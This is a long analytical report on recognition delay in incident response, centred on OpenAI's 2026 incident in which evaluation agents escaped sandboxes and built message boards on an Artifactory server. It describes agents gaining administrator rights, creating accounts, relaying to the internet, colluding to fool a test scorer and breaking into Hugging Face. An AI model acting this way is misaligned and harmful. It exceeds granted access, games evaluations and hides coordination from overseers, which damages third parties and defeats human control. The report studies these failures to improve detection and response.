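# Recognition delay in AI incident response: why scattered signals are first read as ordinary faults

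## What recognition delay is and how it is measured

Recognition delay is the time between the first recorded signal of a pattern and the moment responders identify the signals as parts of the same pattern. The term applies wherever an organisation learns of trouble in pieces, such as a security team reading logs, a car maker reading complaints or a health department reading case reports. Each signal on its own usually has an ordinary explanation, which is often right.

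An administrator account that nobody on the team remembers creating is a concern because it can change settings, install software and create more accounts. Intruders create such accounts to keep their access to a system without leaving a remote-access tool on it, according to *Create Account*, an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. But administrators also create accounts all the time. Elastic, a company that sells security-monitoring software, tells analysts that account creation is a common task with a high chance of being legitimate, and asks them to rule out harmless explanations before investigating further. Scripts and software installers also create accounts, which can cause false alarms, according to the documentation for one detection rule, *Windows User Account Creation*. Splunk, another vendor, suggests asking an administrator whether there was a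 valid service request for the account.

This is sound advice, and it means that a response team considers the harmless explanation for the account first. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, stated in its technical report on the incident that AI agents created two unknown administrator accounts at the company on June 26, 2026, and that responders found evidence of an unauthorised persistent user on July 5.

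### One ticket's way through a response team

Suppose the account appears at 2:10 a.m. on a company's build server, the machine that assembles its software. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, defines an event as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets, including both ordinary logins and break-ins. So far, the account's appearance is only an event. Monitoring software detects the account and sends an alert, an automatic notice that something measured has departed from what was expected. The guide recommends that organisations consider having certain alerts open a ticket automatically, and this one does.

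In the morning an analyst picks up the ticket for triage, the first sorting of an alert or report by likely cause, urgency and responsible team. Nelson and colleagues say the analyst should first verify that an incident has occurred, then estimate its severity and urgency. Under the definition they take from US law, an incident endangers information or a system without lawful authority, violates law or security policy, or is about to do one of these. Verification is difficult here because the new account could be an incident or routine maintenance, depending on who created it and with whose permission, and the alert includes neither fact. The analyst therefore compares the account with existing ones and with the recent work of the system's owners, a check that a California government procedure, *4.11 Monitoring account creation SO*, also prescribes. There was a software upgrade over the weekend,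 and upgrades create accounts.

The analyst now assigns a severity, which determines who hears of the incident and how fast they must act. Nelson and colleagues warn against handling incidents first come, first served, because no team has the staff for it. They describe weighing risk and setting priorities as perhaps the most critical decision points in the process. A low severity puts the ticket in a queue of minor fixes and keeps it from colleagues who may have seen another part of the same pattern.

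If the analyst had been uneasy, the next step would have been escalation, which means passing the matter to people with more authority or different expertise. The NIST guide uses "escalation" for adding resources or changing time frames and "elevation" for bringing in higher management, but in everyday usage "escalation" covers both. If the team had decided that the account was hostile, it would have moved to containment, which means stopping an incident from spreading. The team might have disabled the account or cut the server off from the network. Containment can happen before anyone understands the cause, or without anyone ever understanding it. For example, a technician who wipes and rebuilds a server to fix a disk fault may remove an intruder and never learn that there was one.

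### Five times that reports often merge

Suppose the analyst was wrong about the upgrade. The rest of this invented case might run as follows.

| Date and time | What happens | What it marks |
|---|---|---|
| March 3, 02:10 | An intruder creates the account, and the server logs it | First occurrence |
| March 3, 02:14 | Monitoring software sends an alert | First detection |
| March 3, 09:30 | The analyst attributes the account to the upgrade and closes the ticket at low severity | First classification |
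| March 12 | The server's disk fills up, and the platform team adds storage | |
| March 20 | A partner firm complains of odd login attempts, and the help desk blames a faulty script | |
| April 7, 11:00 | An engineer finds that the unknown account owns the files that filled the disk, and that the login attempts came from the same server | Recognition of the pattern |
| April 7, 15:00 | The team disables the account and isolates the server | Containment |

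Detection took four minutes, but recognition took 35 days and almost nine hours. The company could truthfully announce that it detected the intrusion within four minutes and contained it within four hours, because the first figure is measured from the creation of the account and the second from the engineer's discovery. Neither figure includes the five weeks in between, which are most of what a customer or regulator would want to know about.

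First classification is worth dating separately because it determines who investigates next and what they look for. After 09:30 on March 3, nobody was looking for an intruder. The platform team and the help desk each saw a new problem with a plausible local cause, and neither had a reason to ask about a closed ticket.

Recognition is the hardest of the five times to establish. Machines record the times of alerts and shutdowns, but recognition happens when a person connects two pieces of information, and it may leave no trace beyond a chat message. OpenAI's report has a table of key technical events, timed to the minute, with rows for first occurrences, alerts and the start of the shutdown. It has no row for the moment when staff connected their own alert with the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Elsewhere, the report dates that moment only to July 20.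 The omission is natural in a list of technical events, but recognition delay cannot be measured without knowing when staff made that connection.

The starting point is also hard to determine, for a different reason. The delay is measured from the first record, since an event that left no trace can't be dated, but people choose which record counts as the first afterwards, when they know what to look for. A retrospective review, which searches old logs or transcripts for events that went unnoticed when they happened, can move the start back by months. The earliest entry in OpenAI's table is a file that agents wrote on April 20, 2026, more than two months before the unknown accounts. A company that never searched its logs that far back would have reported a shorter delay. Long delays therefore partly reflect thorough searching, and an organisation that searched less thoroughly can appear to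 have recognised an incident faster than one that searched more.

Measuring recognition delay also creates a selection problem, because a delay ends only when somebody recognises the pattern, and patterns that nobody pieced together are left out of the count. *Barry Turner*, a retrospective on another student of disasters, includes a related complaint by the sociologist Charles Perrow that accident investigations examine the systems that failed and leave out those with the same characteristics that did not. An analyst investigating the unknown account therefore cannot learn from a file of known intrusions how many similar accounts turned out to be leftovers from an upgrade.

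### Three points at which a delay can arise

If recognition took five weeks, what to fix depends on where that time went. There are three possibilities.

Sometimes nobody saw the signal. The server logged the new account, but no rule matched it and nobody read the log. This is the failure that more monitoring can fix, within limits. Nelson and colleagues recommend regular manual reviews of logs for technologies that automation cannot cover well, but note that there are generally so many potentially adverse events that software has to filter them before people can read any.

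In the invented case, someone saw each signal and misread it. The disk was full, and adding storage fixed that, but the staff treated three related events as separate. The standard remedy is correlation. The NIST guide recommends sending logs to a small number of servers and using software that gathers related data from several sources. This can still fail to connect related events. Elastic's guide directs analysts to check other alerts for the same user or machine from the past 48 hours. On March 3 there were none, and when the disk filled nine days later, the account was well outside that window. The partner's complaint came through the help desk and may never have reached a log.

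The remaining possibility is that a person or system read the signal correctly but nobody acted on it. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a criminological study of that year's AI incidents, describes such a case from Hugging Face's own account. During the intrusion of July 2026, the company's security system joined the first signals into a coherent picture of an attack but did not raise the alert's criticality or call the on-call team. More sensors or better correlation would not have helped.

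Whether that last kind of delay counts as recognition delay depends on who has the correct reading. Recognition delay ends when the people running the response identify the pattern, so it continues while the correct reading exists only in a monitoring system or with one engineer whose message nobody answers. Any waiting after they identify the pattern is a delay in the response. Some of that waiting is deliberate. Nelson and colleagues describe teams that let an attacker continue inside a controlled environment to gather evidence, and caution that the attacker may use the time to gain further access.

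An incident can be delayed at one of these points and then again at another. Distinguishing the points also makes it possible to compare fields that share no tools, because a car maker's engineers and a health department's doctors can lose time at the same point for similar reasons.

### Turner's incubation period

The British sociologist Barry Turner used the reports of public inquiries to develop the idea that disasters have a long, quiet early stage, which he set out in "Man-made Disasters" (1978). *Barry Turner* describes his sequence, which starts with an organisation's accepted beliefs about its hazards and precautions that fit those beliefs. During the incubation period that follows, events at odds with the beliefs accumulate without anybody noticing or understanding them. A precipitating event reveals what has built up, the disaster begins, and rescue follows. People revise their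 original beliefs only afterwards. A later paper, *Drifting into failure* (2014), similarly states that accidents follow periods of gradually increasing but essentially unrecognised risk.

Turner limited the incubation period to chains of events that people overlook or misinterpret. It therefore excludes warnings that people understood but did not act on. If a poor response to a recognised warning was the sole cause of an incident, he thought the incident was more likely to be what he called an accident than a disaster. He offered several reasons why events go unnoticed, from rigid beliefs to a reluctance to fear the worst. He also cautioned against judging decision-makers too harshly in hindsight, which applies to the analyst with the upgrade, for whom "leftover account" was a reasonable guess on the morning of March 3.

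An incubation period can overlap with a recognition delay, but it ends when something breaks, whereas a recognition delay ends when somebody understands what is happening. In the invented case, the engineer pieced the pattern together before anything collapsed, so there was no precipitating event. Recognition can also come after the event. Lemieux and Abouzeid apply Turner's term to the seven weeks between the first message that OpenAI's agents left for one another, in May 2026, and a server outage on July 4. After the outage, OpenAI's staff still did not know what they were dealing with. Recognition took another sixteen days, if one counts up to the day they linked their agents to the Hugging Face break-in.

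### Agents, sandboxes, evaluations and reward hacking

An agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a command line, to complete a task. The model proposes a command, software executes it, and the result goes back to the model, which proposes the next one. Developers usually run agents in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate the code or agent inside it from everything else. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was running one called ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI ran it without the filters that block dangerous cyber activity in its products because it wanted to measure the model's full ability.

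OpenAI uses the term "reward hacking" for cases where a model earns reward without doing the task as its designers intended. One of its agents had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a flaw that let it write files into the environment where the original was stored, then used the flaw to reach the original and copy it. The copy scored well, so training reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI adds that developers sometimes want agents to take shortcuts, which makes it hard to distinguish reward hacking from acceptable behaviour.

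Lemieux and Abouzeid distinguish reward hacking, which exploits the signals used to train or evaluate a model, from unauthorised action, which exceeds the scope someone granted. An agent that leaves its sandbox to look for the answers to a test is doing both. Research teams see reward hacking as a routine nuisance, while security staff handle unauthorised server access, so the same log entry can go to either team. After the incident, OpenAI concluded that agents' behaviour does not always fit neatly into the traditional categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can require alignment, safety, security and post-training specialists to work together.

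## OpenAI, April to early July 2026: agents' notes, unknown accounts and an outage

Most of what the public knows about these eleven weeks comes from OpenAI, whose account is the only detailed one for much of the period. The company published its technical report on August 26, 2026, after engaging the security firm CrowdStrike and other advisers to validate key findings. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, wrote a separate study of the agents' behaviour, but OpenAI set its scope. Jackson and Ford (2026) report in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that three researchers had six days for the study and could examine only the period from June 26 to July 13. Forlini (2026) gives a narrower window, July 7 to 13, in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Neither window covers what OpenAI's staff saw in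 May, and the narrower one leaves out June 27, when staff advised letting a suspicious run continue.

The events centre on one server, which ran a copy of Artifactory, a software-package service made by JFrog. OpenAI gave each training or evaluation run its own isolated container. Many tasks need ordinary software packages, and letting containers fetch them from the public internet would have weakened the isolation, so OpenAI hosted Artifactory inside its research environment. Some runs could also read web pages through a controlled gateway called WebCache. Agents in separate runs had no intended way to communicate, but many logged in to Artifactory with the same credential, and they could leave files there.

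### Notes that nobody was looking for

The first entry in the table in OpenAI's report is an April 20 file on Artifactory, but the report's narrative begins on May 8, with an agent that had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive. The agent had no internet access, so OpenAI had unintentionally given it an impossible task. It kept trying for a long time and attempted to make Artifactory fetch the files for it. This failed, but the agent left a file on the server in the process.

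Forlini (2026), reporting in Fortune on a talk that OpenAI staff gave at the Black Hat security conference on August 5, relays another starting date, May 7. The one-day difference could be due to time zones. Three weeks after the talk, the published starting date had moved 17 days earlier, to April 20, presumably because someone had searched further.

On May 12 an agent needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent in another environment might have the file and left a note on Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes the next day and began to add their own. OpenAI calls the result a message board.

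The server recorded these first signals, but OpenAI reports no alert and no human sighting before late May. This is not very surprising, since the agents had permission to log in to Artifactory and could post notes without exploiting any flaw, which left little for a monitor that looks for break-ins to detect. The odd part was the content of the notes and the agents' reasoning about them. OpenAI already had software that monitored chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts, but this monitoring focused more on the company's internal use of coding agents than on research runs. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, citing Reuters, adds that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that OpenAI did not monitor by default. Evaluations also produced so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up.

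### Around May 26: a team sees the board

At 18:24 UTC on May 26, agents first used Artifactory as a relay to the public internet, relying partly on information from the message board. OpenAI says that "around the same time" an internal team saw an agent using the board and saw instances of disallowed internet access.

OpenAI describes this sighting in one sentence and gives only an approximate date. It does not say which team noticed the activity, how the team noticed it, what the team thought it was, or whether the team told anyone.

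Two journalistic accounts go a little further than that sentence. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, write that OpenAI knew in late May that its models were using a software vulnerability to reach the internet. One team saw some forbidden access, but OpenAI does not say that the team had traced it to a vulnerability. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, summarises the report as showing that OpenAI saw models escaping in late May and let the evaluation run. The documented advice to let an evaluation continue came a month later, on June 27.

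In May, people at OpenAI saw both main elements of the incident: agents were leaving messages for one another, and they were getting online when they should not have been able to. OpenAI's published material does not show whether the team misread the activity or read it correctly and did not pass it on. Nothing in the chronology for the following month looks like a response. By June 4 agents could use Artifactory to reach any outside address they chose, and by June 12 they were using it to query an internal service. On June 17 agents held their first confirmed two-way exchange on a second Artifactory server.

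One reason a competent team could have seen all this and moved on is that sandbox escapes seem to have been fairly familiar at OpenAI. An anonymous employee told TIME, as relayed by The Decoder, that models had broken out of sandboxes before and that the company always tried to patch them. A team that saw escapes as a known kind of bug would leave another one to whoever maintains the sandbox. The employee was speaking generally, though, and may have known nothing about the May sighting.

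The notes could also be read innocently, as an agent's memos to itself. According to Reuters' sources, as cited by The Decoder, an agent had earlier left notes that appeared to be for future versions of itself, with instructions for getting around internal restrictions. It is unclear whether those notes were part of the Artifactory board. A memo from an agent to itself is much less alarming than a channel between agents, but the two can look identical. OpenAI's later review of training found that agents often began writing notes as a form of memory or to test a system, and that other agents then found them and sometimes inferred that they were not alone.

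The logs for May 26 also held evidence of activity at Hugging Face. Over about an hour and a quarter that evening, agents in another research workload reached the internet through WebCache. Using Hugging Face login tokens they had found exposed online, they requested a new repository and set up a small relay on the site. OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting this activity to the July intrusion. It does not say when its staff first learned of the activity.

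Meanwhile, someone outside the company was reading similar messages. Business Today's *Thousands of OpenAI agents made 15,000 edits on German programming wiki* reports that the moderator of the site, DseWiki, noticed spam posts on June 2. By June 16, the site was receiving thousands of edits within a week. The posters signed themselves as agents, about half of them with names that suggested a link to OpenAI, and they traded ways to cheat in tests. The moderator deleted the pages one by one in the evenings. The edits stopped on June 22. Treating the posts as spam was reasonable for someone who had a website to clean and could not see the similar notes that agents were leaving on OpenAI's servers.

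### June 27: a correct explanation and no stop

On June 26, agents exploited a flaw in the way Artifactory renewed login tokens and obtained administrator rights. They then created the two administrator accounts, at 20:28 and 20:37 UTC, one of them with a name ending in "-admin". The report's narrative mentions only one of these accounts, but its table lists both. At 23:01 the agents downloaded a type of plugin that can run commands on the server. OpenAI reports no alert about any of this at the time, so, as with the notes of early May, the system recorded the accounts but nobody looked at them.

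An alert came on June 27, but it was for a port sweep that a monitoring tool had detected in the research environment. Intruders use port sweeps to find their next target, checking one machine after another to see which will accept a connection. Responders investigated and linked the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation that was, in OpenAI's words, "using Artifactory as an improvised message board and a network pivot". A pivot is a foothold from which an intruder reaches other machines. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

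The responders identified the source, the channel and the route, apparently in a single investigation. Their explanation was true, unlike the software upgrade explanation in the invented case. The staff's mistake was in what they inferred from it, not a failure to notice.

A port sweep is close to what one would expect from a hacking test with the usual filters off. Attributing the sweep to ExploitGym identifies who is responsible but doesn't settle whether the activity is acceptable, though it is easy to assume that it does. The agents' job was to exploit the targets the evaluation assigned them. Artifactory was part of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and other runs depended on it. A message board also connected runs that OpenAI meant to keep apart. Either fact was a reason to treat the test as out of bounds.

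It is partly understandable that the on-call staff did not pause the evaluation. They probably did not know about the administrator accounts. OpenAI writes that responders in the July 5 investigation were "this time finding" an unauthorised user, which suggests they had not found one earlier. Nobody had reported harm to an outside party. Stopping an evaluation also throws away work, and it may have been awkward, given that OpenAI has since started building tools to halt evaluations quickly. But a pause would have given somebody time to check the server's user list, which contained two accounts about a day old that no member of staff had created.

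In *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, an academic comparison of that year's agent incidents, Raftari (2026) classifies the episode as "detection without decisive escalation". He argues that the organisations he studied could not turn complete evidence into a risk level that forced someone to interrupt the run or investigate further. He seems right that nothing forced them to act, but the evidence on June 27 was incomplete. The responders had an accurate account of part of the activity and were missing the most serious part.

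Their reasoning is unknown. OpenAI does not disclose what severity they assigned, whom they advised, whether they consulted anyone who studies model behaviour, or whether they had heard about the May sighting. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the report contains essentially none of the reasoning of OpenAI's employees. That reasoning would be most useful for this decision. The company's table of key events omits both the May sighting and the June 27 alert, so the hour of the alert is also missing.

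### July 4 to 7: the outage and the repair

The agents carried on. They first ran a plugin on June 29 and used the board to share commands, results and credentials. Late on July 4 the volume of their activity made Artifactory unavailable.

An outage, about the most ordinary signal in this sequence, produced the strongest response. On July 5 monitoring raised an alert, and responders restoring the service noticed unusual activity and opened a security incident, at 19:50 UTC according to OpenAI. They found the unauthorised user, unauthorised repositories, plugins that could run commands, and configuration changes, which together pointed to an administrator-level compromise. The accounts were by then almost nine days old. OpenAI's staff had given the same sequence at Black Hat, with the outage prompting the investigation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems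 before Hugging Face* (2026). If the agents had used the server more lightly, the accounts might well have lasted longer.

July 5 may have gone so differently from June 27 because the evidence was now of a more familiar kind. Security teams have procedures for an unknown administrator on a server, but few have one for test agents that leave each other notes. The outage also affected other users of the service, so somebody had to deal with it whatever they thought of the evaluation.

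OpenAI responded quickly, taking the compromised deployment offline that day, preserving its storage and revoking the agents' credentials. A rebuilt Artifactory came online at 01:16 UTC on July 6, less than five and a half hours after the incident was recorded. The company removed the shared credential from new research workloads, blocked the vulnerable paths and limited the kinds of requests agents could make. It reported the flaw to JFrog on July 6. Around midday UTC that day, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server failed, which must have looked like confirmation that the repair worked. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7.

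The responders repaired the server well. They closed the route by which agents had become administrators and gave the vendor what it needed to fix the product. But they treated the compromised server as the problem. OpenAI states that the existence of the message board, and the significance of agents communicating with one another, "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response at that time".

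That is hard to reconcile with the events of June 27 unless people had stopped passing the information on. Responders had identified the message board eight days earlier, and an internal team had seen it about a month before that. Neither finding had reached the leaders in charge when the company judged the repair sufficient, at least not in a form they understood. The compromise was correctly identified on July 5, but the larger pattern was misread as a server fault with a known cause and a patch. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* similarly says that the outage led to a lockdown, but that OpenAI did not yet understand the full scale of what it was seeing.

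One heading in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post that accompanied the technical report, is "Message board is wiped and rebuilt". The wipe seems to have been a side effect of replacing the server. The responders had preserved the old storage, so the messages should still have been available, but OpenAI does not say whether anyone opened them before July 20.

Reading the notes would have raised questions that the repair did not address, such as how many runs were taking part, whether agents had already been active outside the company, and what the agents trained while the board was in use had learned from that training. OpenAI reviewed what they had learned only after the intrusion. On July 8, agents of that kind set up a new board, this time by writing messages into folder names.

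Raftari proposes restarting evaluations only after new controls address the mechanism of the failure and a supervised attack on the revised boundary confirms that they hold. OpenAI describes no such test before July 7. Agents reached the public internet again at 00:06 UTC on July 8, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online.

### Counting the days

On July 20, OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in. The counts below are calculated from the dates in OpenAI's report. The first column of figures counts up to July 11, when the agents first compromised Hugging Face's production systems.

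| Signal | Who saw it at the time | Days to July 11 | Days to July 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 20: first file | Nobody reported | 82 | 91 |
| May 12: first note | Nobody reported | 60 | 69 |
| About May 26: board and internet access | An internal team | about 46 | about 55 |
| June 26: administrator accounts | Nobody until July 5 | 15 | 24 |
| June 27: port sweep | On-call responders | 14 | 23 |
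| July 5: compromised server | Incident responders | 6 | 15 |

The recognition delay is 91 days on a strict definition, which counts from the April file because it is the first record. But that was a single file that nobody had a reason to open, so the 55 days since a person first saw the board are a fairer measure of how the organisation performed.

Every count includes the same last nine days. There was no break-in at Hugging Face to recognise before July 11, so the earlier days measure how long OpenAI had to read the signals differently and perhaps change the outcome. It is far from certain that this would have worked. Stopping one run on June 27 would have left the board and the administrator accounts in place for other runs. The response of July 5 went much further, and even so, agents were online again within days. An early stop would have been valuable mainly if somebody had used the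 time to ask why separate runs were communicating with each other.

OpenAI admits only that, "with the benefit of hindsight," some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It does not specify which signals, and it does not claim that an earlier response would have prevented the breach, although the headline of Constantin's article puts it that way. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* is more accurate when it describes OpenAI as having "missed and failed to act on" several warnings. The company missed the notes and the new accounts, and it failed to act on the board, which some of its staff knew about in May and again in June.

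### Explanations since August

OpenAI has not publicly explained why the early signals were not escalated further. In the technical report, the company says it is separately reviewing how it responds to alignment incidents in training and evaluation, and looking closely at the practices that shaped detection and response before the intrusion. As of early October 2026, it does not appear to have published the results.

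According to the news site CyberScoop, 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August asking for more details, and Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, issued a subpoena two days before the technical report came out. Axios reports that other attorneys general have asked the company to preserve internal documents. None of these offices seems to have published findings yet about the May sighting or the June 27 decision.

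The most substantial new evidence comes from a New York Times article, *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, published on September 29, 2026. It describes emails in which two employees warned executives, months before the intrusion, that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. Executives replied that the tests needed to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. The employees said that no new security protocols followed. Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson, said the company takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them.

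The newspaper's reporters saw the emails, so the exchange is fairly well attested. It relates only indirectly to June 27, because the emails concerned monitoring in general and nothing published shows that the on-call staff had a release date in mind. The evidence supports little more than the general point that people who know their executives want tests to finish quickly have a reason to let a run continue.

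Forlini mainly blames OpenAI's monitoring technology, which in her reading was inadequate and failed to warn the researchers running the evaluation. This explains April, early May and the administrator accounts well, but it is much less useful for explaining June 27, when a monitor raised an alert and responders understood a good part of it. Raftari blames fragmented ownership, with model evaluation, research infrastructure and corporate security each having different information. This fits better with leaders not knowing in July what responders had found in June. However, he infers it largely from OpenAI's own report, so it adds no independent evidence. The internal records of June 27 would be a better test, because they should show what severity the on-call staff chose and whom they told.

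## July 8 to 20, 2026: two companies investigate one intrusion separately

OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7, and by July 8 agents were using a message board again. OpenAI puts the first message on the rebuilt server at 16:01 UTC that day. That message was probably on a minor board that came before the main one. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the METR and Redwood Research study, describes two boards that agents started about five hours apart, the later of which became the main one.

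OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. About 1,200 took part in the main board, and by the end of July 13 they had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had impossible tasks, which OpenAI had not intended, and they worked together on ways to fool the software that scored the test. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that work, as agents looked for records of other ExploitGym runs that might reveal how the scorer worked. By the afternoon of July 11, about 700 agents were taking part in the attack, and roughly 60% of the messages and files on the board concerned it. Wijk and colleagues found that newcomers joined quickly, with over 90% of 533 agents active on the board in that period taking part.

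The message count is more reliable than the figure of 700 because it comes from a copy of the board itself, while the 700 depends on judgements about what each agent was doing. The researchers had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They also misread at least one term themselves. Until their third visit to OpenAI, they thought "PHASEONE", a word that appeared all over the board, was a stage of a project, but it was the name of an agent.

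The intrusion into Hugging Face's production systems lasted from July 11 to July 13. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, an online replay of the attack, starts on July 9 and covers 17,613 actions, but the agents spent the first two days outside the company's systems. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face later corrected its wording to distinguish the whole campaign, which lasted about four and a half days, from the two and a half days the agents spent inside its infrastructure.

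The table sets the two companies' chronologies side by side. All times are in UTC.

| Date | At Hugging Face | At OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| July 8 | | 16:01: agents write the first message on a new board |
| July 11 | 04:38: agents obtain internal data from a production machine; 16:07: they run their first confirmed command | 05:04: agents post Hugging Face's production credentials on the board |
| July 13 | Staff cut network access; 14:14: last recorded action | 08:46: agents gain administrator rights on the rebuilt Artifactory |
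| July 16 | The company discloses the intrusion | |
| July 17 | | Staff ask Hugging Face whether the breach affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | | 12:03: a monitoring tool sends an alert; 17:37: responders begin stopping ExploitGym runs |
| July 20 | Staff confirm that they have already replaced two credentials | Staff link their agents to the intrusion |

### Hugging Face's weekend

On Saturday, July 11, Hugging Face's software detected the intrusion but, according to Lemieux and Abouzeid, did not rate the alert critical enough to call anyone. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company uses a language model to separate real security signals from daily noise, and that correlating several signals flagged the compromise.

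noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a second-hand summary, gives a different version, in which correlation was what the company lacked and the pieces never formed a single picture during the attack. Both versions agree that the alert had too low a criticality. Hugging Face is better placed to know what its software did, although a company that has just suffered a breach also has a reason to present its detection system favourably.

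The earliest human action that noze and Dubach date is the cutting of network access on Monday, July 13, before the last recorded action at 14:14 UTC. Someone must have read the alert before access was cut, perhaps only that day, since Hugging Face wrote on Thursday, July 16, that it had detected and responded to the intrusion "earlier this week". The last action came 57 hours and 36 minutes after the first leak of internal data, so if the first signals came from the production systems, the alert cannot have waited longer than that. The company has since promised to page a responder within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests that the weekend contributed to the delay.

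By Monday the attack had already lost most of its volume. Dividing noze's daily totals by the hours covered gives about 320 actions an hour on Saturday, 160 on Sunday and 80 on Monday. Wijk and colleagues partly explain the decline by noting that many agents' runs ended early on July 12, including those of all the central coordinators they identified, and that the attack had produced little that helped with the scorer. They do not know why so many runs ended at once, and OpenAI does not report stopping any that day. Monday's cut was still useful because agents had been copying Hugging Face's source code early that morning.

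### An attacker with no name

On July 16, Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion by an autonomous agent system that had carried out many thousands of actions from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes. The company did not know who was behind it. It said the agents seemed to run on software built for security research, with the "used LLM still not known", and suggested that the model was either a commercial one whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an unrestricted one that anyone could download.

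Both suggestions assume that an attacker had obtained a model and aimed it at Hugging Face, so neither covers a developer testing its own model with the safeguards off. Hugging Face wrote that the intrusion matched the "agentic attacker" scenario that the industry had been forecasting, and such a forecast makes a deliberate attack the natural first explanation. The company brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. On July 20, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still described the breach as one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack.

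Hugging Face had a lot of evidence about the intrusion. Its staff recovered agent logs from an outside machine that the agents had used as a launchpad, according to a passage from the company's timeline reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). By July 16 the company had analysed more than 17,000 recorded events. It had first tried commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, so it used an open model on its own machines. From the analysis, staff could reconstruct what the attacker had done and which credentials it had touched, but they could not tell who had started the agents or what task the agents had.

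Some clues hinted at the intrusion's purpose. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggested a connection to ExploitGym and a related benchmark, CyberGym. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent had made every destructive cloud request in a mode that only simulates the action. An extortionist would have had little use for benchmark files or simulated damage. But Hugging Face published its detailed account on July 27, after OpenAI had come forward, so the company may not have understood these clues until it knew what the intrusion was.

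Even afterwards, the logs could be interpreted in different ways. Hugging Face concluded that the agent was trying to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Hugging Face also refers to a single agent, while Wijk and colleagues count about 700. For the victim, hundreds of agents sharing tools and credentials were hard to distinguish from one busy agent.

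The attacker's identity also mattered diplomatically. Schneier expects that the intrusion would have caused an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. Until July 20, Hugging Face had no public basis for ruling out such an origin.

### OpenAI asks about its own data

OpenAI learned of the breach from Hugging Face's disclosure. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, lists this contact under July 16, but he worked from a video of OpenAI's Black Hat talk. The later technical report is probably the better source for the date.

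The question was sensible, since OpenAI had published at least one dataset on the site. But OpenAI asked it as a possible victim. A possible victim checks whether anyone has read its files or used its passwords, and has no particular reason to examine what its own test agents did on the internet the previous weekend. OpenAI does not say what it checked or what Hugging Face replied.

Someone at OpenAI could have noticed that the swarm of agents Hugging Face described, running on security-research software, resembled its own recent incidents. Twice in the preceding three weeks, OpenAI's responders had dealt with agents from a hacking test that misused a shared server. But the people leading incident response had not understood the significance of the first message board, and they had repaired the server and had reason to think the problem was over. Hugging Face's published description was also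 general enough to fit any capable group with a good model and some computing power.

More specific evidence was already on OpenAI's server. Hugging Face's production credentials had been on the message board since 05:04 UTC on July 11, less than half an hour after the first leak of internal data. Anyone reading the board that afternoon would have seen that most of the messages concerned an attack on a named company. OpenAI's report doesn't mention any alert between July 8 and July 19, or any employee reading the board during those days.

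### July 19: an alert about something else

An alert about separate activity finally led OpenAI to the Hugging Face intrusion. At 12:03 UTC on Sunday, July 19, a monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related calls (requests about who may access what) by roles belonging to the research Artifactory. Staff linked the activity to an ExploitGym run. Agents were now breaking into OpenAI's own research infrastructure, though the company says these actions were not part of the chain of events that led to the Hugging Face compromise.

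That day's activity was more loosely connected to the intrusion. Some of the agents ran on a different internal model, and they regained administrator rights with key material that the earlier activity had left on the server, six days after the intrusion ended. Judging by OpenAI's own chronology, the company would have had no internal alert to follow if no agent had conspicuously attacked it that Sunday.

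On June 27, on-call staff had let a run continue, but this time responders stopped the evaluation. They began shutting down active runs at 17:37 UTC, five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. An administrator account that an agent created at 16:48 was gone by 00:55 the next morning, about eight hours later, whereas the two accounts from June had lasted almost nine days.

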